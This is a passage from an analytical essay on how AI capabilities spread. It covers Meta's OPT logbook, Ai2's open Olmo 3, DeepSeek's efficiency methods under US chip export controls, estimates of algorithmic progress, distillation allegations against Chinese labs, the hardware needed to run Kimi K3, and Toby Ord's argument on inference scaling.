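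The early history of the bomb supports them. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had helped to build it at Los Alamos. Yet the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, and Britain did not test one until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped designing and testing, the skill could die out, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it. But part of the Soviet and British delay came from having to make plutonium, just as part of the delay in matching GPT-3 came from a shortage of chips. The dates alone don't show how much of either delay was due to missing skill.

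The comparison with nuclear weapons fails when a developer publishes a model's weights. Someone with a blueprint for a bomb still needs much of the designers' skill to build it, whereas someone with the weights of OPT-175B has the finished product and does not need to know how Meta's engineers rescued the training run. Tacit knowledge was therefore a much stronger barrier to building the next model than to using one already released. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, along with code that could run the model on 16 V100s. *IEEE Spectrum* reported doubts that many researchers would benefit, but Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the money and skill to run a model like GPT-3 on their own equipment. Only about a dozen such models existed, nearly all of them built by large companies or with their help.

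Know-how about training has also spread faster than know-how about bombs, because engineers keep turning it into software and lessons. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputing course included a session called *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), which spent about an hour on keeping a training run going through checkpoints and automatic restarts. Meta's engineers had learned much of this while on call. Practice also seems to have made training more reliable. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. That is more than eight a day, but only about a third of OPT-175B's rate per chip.

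### Publishing everything

These results all date from before 2025. There is now little practical reason to rebuild GPT-3, because as of October 2026 anyone can download small models that far outperform it. The leading laboratories now publish so little about their methods that an outsider who wants to repeat a modern training run has to turn to the few groups that publish nearly everything.

The best known of them is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, along with the training data, the code and checkpoints from every stage. Ai2 estimated that the larger model took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost around $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

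Checkpoints make smaller experiments affordable. The main stage of Olmo 3's training used nearly 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the next stage used a more carefully chosen 100 billion. To test different text in the second stage, a researcher can start from the checkpoint before it and repeat about 2% of the work, for perhaps $50,000. Other developers also reuse the data. Marin, an open project led from Stanford, used part of an earlier Ai2 collection when training its own 8-billion-weight model in 2025.

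A published recipe does not prevent hardware failures. LLM360, another open project, trained a model of 65 billion weights on 480 GPUs, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare machines ready and saved 360 checkpoints so that each restart would lose little work. Records of such problems are still scarce. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on another family of open models, says that developers have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions", and gives Meta's 2022 logbook as its example.

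These groups publish everything, but they have not caught up with the frontier either. Ai2 reported that its 32-billion-weight reasoning model was trained on about a sixth as much text as Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released seven months earlier, and came close to matching it. Both trailed the best closed models of the time, which have improved a great deal since. Ai2 has far fewer chips than the leading laboratories and lacks whatever data and methods they keep secret, so its results alone cannot show which holds it back more.

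## DeepSeek: catching up with restricted chips

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is a better case than Ai2 for separating the effect of scarce chips from the effect of missing knowledge. From 2022 the US government limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy, while much of the research they needed stayed public. DeepSeek nevertheless released models in December 2024 and January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. It may have done this by using better algorithms, by obtaining chips that the controls failed to stop, or by training on the answers of American models. All three explanations could be true, and each has different implications for how useful a copy of the code or weights is.

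### What the controls denied

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips without a licence. The rule covered only chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. The second speed matters because the chips in a large training run must constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits.

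Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that matched its speed on AI calculations but had links less than half as fast. A year later the department dropped link speed as a criterion, which restricted the H800 too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed but more memory, so it suited inference better than training. The US government required licences for the H20 in April 2025 but relented that summer, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

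The US also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips, so Chinese manufacturers could not easily make substitutes. Chinese laboratories still had chips, but good ones became harder to get.

### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, about twice as many chips as Meta had used for OPT-175B. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $5.576 million.

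That figure is the cost of one successful run, though many people took it as the price of catching up with Silicon Valley. DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and all the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the machines. At $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. If DeepSeek's experiments took ten times the resources of the final run, as Meta had warned they can, the computing for V3 cost over $50 million.

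R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, is V3 with further training in reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of this stage at $294,000, for 147,000 H800-hours at the same $2 rate. More than two-thirds of that went on an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero, and the total excludes the cost of training V3. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100s for preparatory experiments on smaller models.

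The V3 run was still cheap for what it produced. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. That is eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3 took, and V3 performed better in DeepSeek's tests. But hardly any university could have paid for a run of V3's size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text, so V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or ten times as many as GPT-3.

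### Getting more from each chip

The largest saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. Most of the model's weights are in small blocks called experts, and a routing component selects a few experts for each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it does about an eighteenth of the calculation that a conventional model of the same size would need. The design doesn't save memory, because the machines still have to hold every expert.

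If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead monitored the load on each expert during training. After each step, it slightly lowered the routing scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory and the chips multiply them faster, but rounding is coarser. A poor choice of number format can ruin a training run, as BigScience found with float16, so DeepSeek kept higher precision where errors would do the most harm.

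V3 also compresses the key-value cache, the record a model keeps of the text it has already read. This leaves more of the chip's memory free when people use the model.

The export rule had slowed the H800's links, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote a training schedule in which the chips calculate on one batch of text while the data for another batch is in transit. As long as the calculation takes longer than the transfer, the slow links add almost no training time. The engineers also wrote their own low-level code for moving data between machines.

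DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3, whereas Meta's engineers had done so repeatedly with OPT-175B. DeepSeek published its methods and weights, so little of this work remained secret. But developing the methods took engineers who understood the chips as well as the models, and an owner who could pay for failed experiments.

### The V4 models

DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation of models in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. Even with better methods, DeepSeek needed about three times as much computation for pre-training as it had for V3, by the same rule of thumb.

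The clearest gains are in running the model. When V4-Pro works with a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the calculation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the cache. It compresses the record of earlier text more heavily and, in some layers, consults only selected parts of it. Reasoning models use a lot of inference, both when customers run them and when developers train them on long problems, so these savings help a company with few chips in both cases.

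The V4 engineers also worked out how fast the links between chips need to be. If a chip performs *C* operations per second and can exchange *B* bytes per second, the transfers hide completely behind the calculation in V4-Pro's expert layers as long as

*C* / *B* ≤ 6,144 operations per byte.

A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second therefore needs links of about 100 gigabytes per second, and faster links would improve performance little. This result depends on V4-Pro's design, but it suggests limiting link speed was a weak way to hold back a skilled laboratory. A limit on computing speed, which the US adopted in 2023, is harder to overcome through better engineering.

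DeepSeek estimated that its best V4 model trailed the leading closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. The UK's AI Security Institute found V4-Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. For most of 2025, the institute estimated the gap at six to ten months.

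### How far better algorithms can replace chips

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less computation a model needs each year to reach a fixed level of ability. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated that this amount fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a new estimate with more recent models. They first combined 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability is

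*capability* = *k* × ln(*training compute*) + *b*,

where *k* gives the benefit of more computation and *b* the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, where the recipe hardly changes, and found an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> a year, or about 6.

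That factor of 6 is uncertain because it depends on three families of Meta's Llama models. Two give factors of 4 and 5, but the third gives 20, and the authors could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave a higher figure. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least training computation so far. The median slope implies that the computation needed falls 16-fold each year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold, although the author chose the weights subjectively. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Rohin Shah, who worked on the Rosetta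 Stone paper, agreed in an online exchange that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

"Catch-up" progress is the right quantity for DeepSeek, which was trying to reach levels that others had already reached. The rate determines how long a company with fewer chips has to wait. Suppose it has 1/*R* of the leader's training computation, and the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. It matches the leader's present model after

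*t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

For a company with a tenth of the leader's computation, the estimates give very different delays.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Delay with a tenth of the leader's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

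If the computation needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, six months of progress makes up for a disadvantage of only about 2.4 to 1. A six-month lag is therefore hard to explain by algorithms alone if DeepSeek had a tenth of its rivals' computation. Either the disadvantage was smaller, progress was faster, or DeepSeek had other help. American laboratories rarely disclose how much computation they use, so outsiders can't say how large the disadvantage was.

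There are also reasons to distrust the highest rates. Newer models may do well on tests because developers tuned them to those tests, or because the questions had leaked into the training text. Many are reasoning models, which need less computation for training partly because they use more to answer. And if a cheap model was trained on an expensive model's answers, fitting a line through the most efficient models would count the whole saving as the result of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data for a similar reason.

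The rate looks much lower in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools one estimate for inference with three for training to get about 2.5-fold a year. The inference estimate alone is about 3.2-fold, based on the computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after subtracting improvements in hardware. Because this estimate concerns running a model more than training one, it does not refute the higher figures, but it is a reason not to apply a training rate to the whole cost of AI.

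### Gains that appear only at scale

All of these rates rest on the assumption that a better algorithm helps a small developer as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found it badly wrong for the period up to 2023.

They started from the 2024 study's estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient in eleven years. They removed individual improvements from small models, such as newer optimisers and ways of encoding word order, and measured how much more computation the models then needed. All the changes together, including the move to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding estimates from other research for better data, mixtures of experts and better ways of splitting text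 into tokens brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the efficiency gain by training models of increasing size. The transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM around 2017. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to the scale of notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching to early transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. Dividing computation better between model size and training text, the correction that came too late for OPT-175B and BLOOM, cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes made up 88% of the gain they could account for.

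So a laboratory with large clusters gained thousands of times in efficiency from ideas that gave a small one less than a hundred. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts an extreme version of this into a formula. In the usual model, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute, *A* × *T*. In the extreme version it is

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

so once *A* is larger than *T*, a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer gets more computation.

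The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, and V3 has 23,000 times as many, so their figures for large models are extrapolated far beyond what they tested. Their study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Causation may also run the other way, because researchers whose budgets kept growing may have looked for methods that work well on large clusters. If so, researchers who are short of chips might find methods that work well on small ones. DeepSeek's work on slow links is some evidence that scarcity does redirect research, though its aim was still to train very large models.

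The finding is consistent with DeepSeek's account of itself. V3 took about 250 times as much computation as the 2023 scale at which Gundlach and colleagues made their comparison, so DeepSeek was well inside the range where the large gains appear. The export controls had left it enough chips to benefit from published ideas. A volunteer group with a few dozen chips could read the same papers but gain far less from them. Much tighter controls might slow algorithmic progress itself, because a laboratory that cannot run large experiments cannot discover which ideas work at scale.

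### Chips bought early, rented or smuggled

DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s acquired before the controls began. DeepSeek also bought the H800s for the V3 run legally if it got them before the October 2023 rule, so it could have achieved its best-known result without smuggled chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, many of them the weaker versions made for China. If that is roughly right, the V3 run used about 4% of those chips. The rest would have been available for the experiments that the $5.6 million cost figure excludes.

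Chinese companies can also get around the rules by renting chips. The rules mainly restrict shipment, so a company can pay for time on a cluster in another country without importing anything. Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the low end of that range is about five times the number of chips in the V3 cluster.

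In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a specific accusation of this kind against Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory. He alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with the GB300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. NDTV reported that Moonshot had not responded.

To the extent that Chinese laboratories obtained good chips in these ways, their success is weaker evidence that ideas can replace hardware. They went to a good deal of trouble and expense to get chips, which supports the capacity claim instead.

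### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation saves the developer of the student model the work of discovering good answers. A model that learns to solve a hard kind of problem by trial and error may fail thousands of times before it succeeds. A teacher model that can already solve such problems supplies worked solutions, and the student learns to produce similar text. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or supply new practice problems.

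Developers do this openly with their own models. DeepSeek used its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match them on text that the single model had written. This method works best when the developer can see the probability the teacher model assigns to each possible next token. Customers of a closed model generally see only the finished text. A model trained on that text learns less, but can still learn a great deal.

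In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of secretly distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says it wanted |
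|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use of tools |

Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and traces of the infrastructure behind them. It said industry partners had, in some cases, seen the same actors on their own platforms. The request data for Moonshot matched the public profiles of its senior staff, according to Anthropic. The company also said it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

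These are a competitor's claims, and Anthropic published counts and descriptions but not the records behind them. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls and used the allegations to argue for them. It argued that much of the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories comes from American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that controls fail. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, which is sound, because a student model still has to train on the collected outputs.

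The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each laboratory gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of the total. At 2,000 tokens each, they would come to 300 million tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. A small set of excellent examples can matter far more than its size suggests, as the fine-tuning experiments with 1,000 examples showed. But 150,000 conversations are too few to teach a model all its facts and language skills, so distillation cannot account for V3's pre-training or for the engineering that made it cheap.

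OpenAI had made a similar complaint against DeepSeek after R1 appeared. In material published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though V3's training text came from web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models. That is plausible, and it would make some leakage between models unavoidable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, placed Anthropic's accusations in a longer dispute over where fraud ends and ordinary industry practice begins. Using fake accounts and evading a regional ban are easier to condemn than training on a model's answers, which most developers do in some form.

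### The accusation over Kimi K3

The dispute grew in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American models. In the same statement as his allegation about chips, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, *South China Morning Post*). He said Moonshot had an internal platform that could switch between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He said he had no objection to distillation that makes smaller, more efficient models, but objected to covert copying on an industrial scale.

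Within a day, researchers replied that the government had shown no evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some also pointed to K3's technical innovations. NDTV quoted a pseudonymous commentator who claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to distill. Even if true, this would not rule out distillation late in post-training, or from an earlier Claude model.

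The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. It does not show whether Moonshot collected that text through fake accounts or picked it up from the web, or whether any of it came from Fable 5. Beijing had earlier dismissed such complaints by American companies as groundless.

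Judging the export controls by K3 requires better evidence on both allegations. If Moonshot trained on GB300s and on Fable's answers, K3 shows what a Chinese laboratory can do after evading the restrictions. If it did neither, the restrictions left a gap of only a few months.

### What the shortage of chips still decided

Chinese companies have made more progress replacing Nvidia's chips for running models than for training them. When DeepSeek released V4, Republic World's *US-China AI Race Heats Up As DeepSeek’s V4 Lands With Huawei Chips* described the models as "powered by" chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei claimed only that its Ascend chips were compatible with them, and DeepSeek had tested its method for hiding data transfers on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. V4's ability to run on Ascend chips is not evidence that DeepSeek trained it on them.

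In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team had used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to post-train V4-Pro, adjusting all of its weights (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training usually takes much less computation than pre-training. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

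DeepSeek reportedly plans to go further and train its next model, V5, on Huawei Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to a 3 November report in *STAR Market Daily*, a Chinese financial newspaper, which cited several industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950. The reports of this plan rely on unnamed sources and came more than four years after the first controls.

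This case partly confirms the software assumption. Published ideas helped a company with limited hardware build a model near the frontier, and each saving in computation reduces the number of chips the next company needs. A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers. This gives it less than a copy of the closed model, because it gets answers only to the questions it asks, and the answers are of little use unless its own model is already capable.

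DeepSeek is a poor example of code being enough. It had thousands of good chips, very skilled engineers and a rich parent company, and V4-Pro needed about three times as much computation as V3. Its efficiency gains also did little to reduce the advantage of companies with more hardware, because DeepSeek published them. An American laboratory can apply the same methods on a larger cluster, much as Karpathy feared Google would do with OpenAI's.

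## Kimi K3: a near-frontier model that anyone may download and few can run

DeepSeek had good ideas but limited chips. Since 27 July 2026, anyone has been able to download Moonshot AI's finished Kimi K3 model, but most people lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot gave away nearly everything that mattered if the software assumption is right, but if the capacity claim is right, the release mainly helped those who already owned many expensive chips or could afford to rent them.

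### What Moonshot released

Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 16 July, eleven days before it published the weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, accepts up to a million tokens at once, and was the first open model of roughly 3 trillion weights. Like DeepSeek's V3, it is a mixture of experts, and its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. According to Moonshot's model card, each token uses 104 billion weights, about 3.7% of the total, but the machines running K3 have to hold all 2.8 trillion.

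Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed overall behind the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card shows that the gap was small on many tests.

| Test (score in %) | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
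| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |

Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, with K3 set to its maximum reasoning effort. Some comparisons are also unequal. K3 beat both rivals on the SWE-Marathon test, but a fallback model took over from Fable 5 on 35% of the tasks.

Some press coverage made stronger claims for K3 than Moonshot did. The newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that K3 topped the WebDev Arena leaderboard within hours and was the first open model to beat every closed one on a blind coding benchmark. That is a single leaderboard, and Moonshot's own tables do not show that K3 was the best model overall. American laboratories have since released stronger closed models.

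### Fitting the weights into memory

Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights of only 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that size 2.8 trillion weights would fill

2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes. Runpod, a company that rents out chips, explains that only the experts' weights are stored in 4 bits. The other parts use 16 bits, and each group of 4-bit weights also needs a scaling factor, so the average is about 4.5 bits per weight.

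Dividing 1,561 gigabytes by the memory of one chip gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold the file, but in practice people use more.

| Nvidia chip | Memory | Fewest that could hold the file | Chips in working set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 or more |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The numbers in the last column are higher partly because servers usually contain eight chips and because the chips also need memory for the text they are working on. Eight B200s fall short by just 25 gigabytes, so their owner needs another eight. Most of the working set-ups come from SGLang, an open-source program for running models. vLLM is a similar program, and its developers' *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that K3 "can barely fit" in one machine with eight B300s.

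Moonshot's launch post recommends, but does not require, 64 or more accelerators for K3, because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share fast links.

Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for eight B300s, or about $1,700 a day. At the same rate, 64 would cost $575 an hour, or about $5 million a year. Large customers pay much less. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* assumes rents of $2.26 to $3.00 per chip-hour, at which 64 chips would cost $1.3 million to $1.7 million a year. Buying the 64 chips at an assumed $50,000 each would cost $3.2 million, before power and buildings.

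K3 also runs on older chips. The day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, a chip that vLLM's guidance did not include, for $64 an hour. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the company started the software. At that price, a small business can rent the hardware for an afternoon, though few people can own it.

Running the model also takes some skill, though far less than training it, and a competent engineer has enough. Runpod's guide advises allowing about an hour, mostly for moving the weights, and warns that the server refuses connections for about half an hour while it loads. Moonshot cautions that K3's output may become highly unstable if the harness does not pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

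### How many copies a cluster can serve

One set of weights in memory can serve several conversations at once, each with its own record of the text so far. In Runpod's set-up, eight B300s handle 16 conversations of up to 128,000 tokens. Together the chips have 2,304 gigabytes of memory, and the weights leave 743 gigabytes free, or about 46 for each conversation.

If a cluster has *M* gigabytes of memory and loads *r* sets of weights, each of size *W*, and a conversation needs *q*, then it can hold about

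(*M* − *rW*) / *q* conversations.

An owner of 64 B300s could run them as eight separate machines, each with its own set of weights, and serve 128 conversations. As one pool with a single set of weights, the same chips would have room for about 360. The second figure is slightly too high because a pool keeps duplicates of some weights, but eight times the hardware can still serve far more than eight times the users, which is why Moonshot recommends large groups of chips.

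DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. The same number of B300s, arranged in pools of 64, could hold about 11,600 conversations with K3 at once. A government or large company could use that many AI workers, while a university department with one machine would have 16.

The speed of the same published file also depends on the hardware and setup. Lambda, another cloud company, ran K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at a time, and each user received about 9 tokens a second. vLLM's developers gave a single user 118 tokens a second on 16 newer GB300s, and 370 after they added a small "draft" model that predicts the next few tokens for K3 to check in one pass. At these speeds, a hard problem that takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning would keep Lambda's user waiting an hour and a half, and vLLM's a little over two minutes.

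### Ord's argument about inference

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, generalized from this kind of inequality in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025). He argued that weights become less important as AI systems depend more on the computation they use while working.

As a rule of thumb for comparing extra inference with extra training, he suggested that

*effective orders of magnitude* = *those of pre-training* + 0.7 × *those of inference*,

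where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Using 100 times as much inference would then improve a model about as much as 25 times as much training.

Someone with a copy of the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. Ord imagined that training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while inference compute grows a hundredfold. A thief would save the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year anyway, but would still have to pay the larger cost of inference. The same chips would run only a hundredth as many copies, so the cluster with room for 11,600 conversations could hold only 116. Ord concluded that open-weight models could become "much less valuable" to their users, and less dangerous as a way of spreading capabilities.

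That October he published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It says that the benefits and risks of open weights fall only "somewhat", and it adds a new objection. Someone seeking information about a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, and can use a great deal of computation on each. Such a person can get the required performance from more models than before, including weaker ones, so inference scaling might make this kind of misuse easier.

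Ord does not say why he softened the claim. The new objection is the most likely reason, since it appears in the section on stolen weights and he refers back to it in the section on open weights. But he also toned down claims elsewhere. In February he wrote that inference scaling was "breaking" the strategy of regulating models by their training compute, and in October he wrote that it would "complicate" that strategy. GovAI says its technical reports receive extensive feedback, so reviewers may have asked for more caution throughout.

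The materials for the objection were already in the February paper. An appendix there gives the total computation for a model over its lifetime as roughly

*C* ≈ *ND* + *C*<sub>post-training</sub> + *dNI*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of questions people ask and *I* the number of tokens in each answer. Running the model costs more than pre-training it once *dI*, the total number of tokens it generates, exceeds *D*. Ord took *D* to be about 10<sup>13</sup> for a model like GPT-4. He noted that someone with a single question could let the model generate trillions of tokens before the cost became comparable to that of training.

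A small user is far from that point. At 298 tokens a second, Lambda's 16 chips would generate about 9.4 billion tokens a year and take more than a thousand years to reach 10<sup>13</sup>. For their owner, the free training is worth far more than the inference costs. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can pass 10<sup>13</sup> tokens quickly, so Ord's original argument holds for it. The value of a copy of the weights, relative to the other costs, therefore falls as an organisation uses the model more.

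The argument also depends on where developers spend the extra computation. Ord discusses a second possibility, in which a laboratory lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. With a search through possible moves, it reached a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without the search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Someone who copied the program would have needed plenty of computing power for superhuman play but almost none for professional-level play.

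K3 depends on inference in both ways. It always reasons before answering, at maximum effort by default, so its users pay for a lot of inference. But it learned to reason well during training, and the downloaded weights include that ability. Ord's revised wording, with "somewhat", therefore fits K3 better than his original.

### Renting a copy

People without the chips to run K3 can use it over the internet through companies that host it. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but only $0.30 per million for input it has recently processed. Runpod also charges by the token, and Nvidia hosts a trial version.

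This is usually cheaper than renting the hardware. At $3 per chip-hour, Lambda's set-up would cost $48 an hour, or about $45 to process four million tokens of input and generate one million of output. Moonshot would charge $27 for the same work, even if none of the input qualified for the discount. SemiAnalysis calculates that a well-run cluster of B300s can serve K3 for 10 to 14 cents per million tokens, input and output combined. That figure is for coding agents, which reread the same text many times, so it is only loosely comparable with Lambda's. SemiAnalysis's page also lists a fastest time per token of 0.0 milliseconds, which is impossible, so its figures need checking. Still, a busy host can clearly spread its costs over much more work than someone with a single machine.

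Hosted access lets more people use K3, but it leaves them in much the same position as customers of a closed model. The host can raise its price, keep records or refuse service. Runpod does not let users fine-tune K3 through its shared service, though users who rent the chips and load the weights themselves can fine-tune it. Databricks, an American company that offers Moonshot's models, forbids its customers from using the models or their output to build a competing model.

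Renting chips by the hour gives customers more independence. They control the weights and can modify them, and the supplier may know little about what the chips are used for. For a brief task, this is close to owning the system. An organisation that needs K3 every day, however, comes to depend on the chip supplier instead of the model supplier.

States and the largest companies need neither kind of rental, because they have their own chips. The chips do not have to be Nvidia's. vLLM supported AMD's MI355X from the first day, and its recipe for K3 links to a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. SGLang lists set-ups with 32 of Huawei's accelerators. A Chinese ministry or an American cloud company could therefore use K3 almost at once, on hardware it might already have.

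### Smaller files and better software

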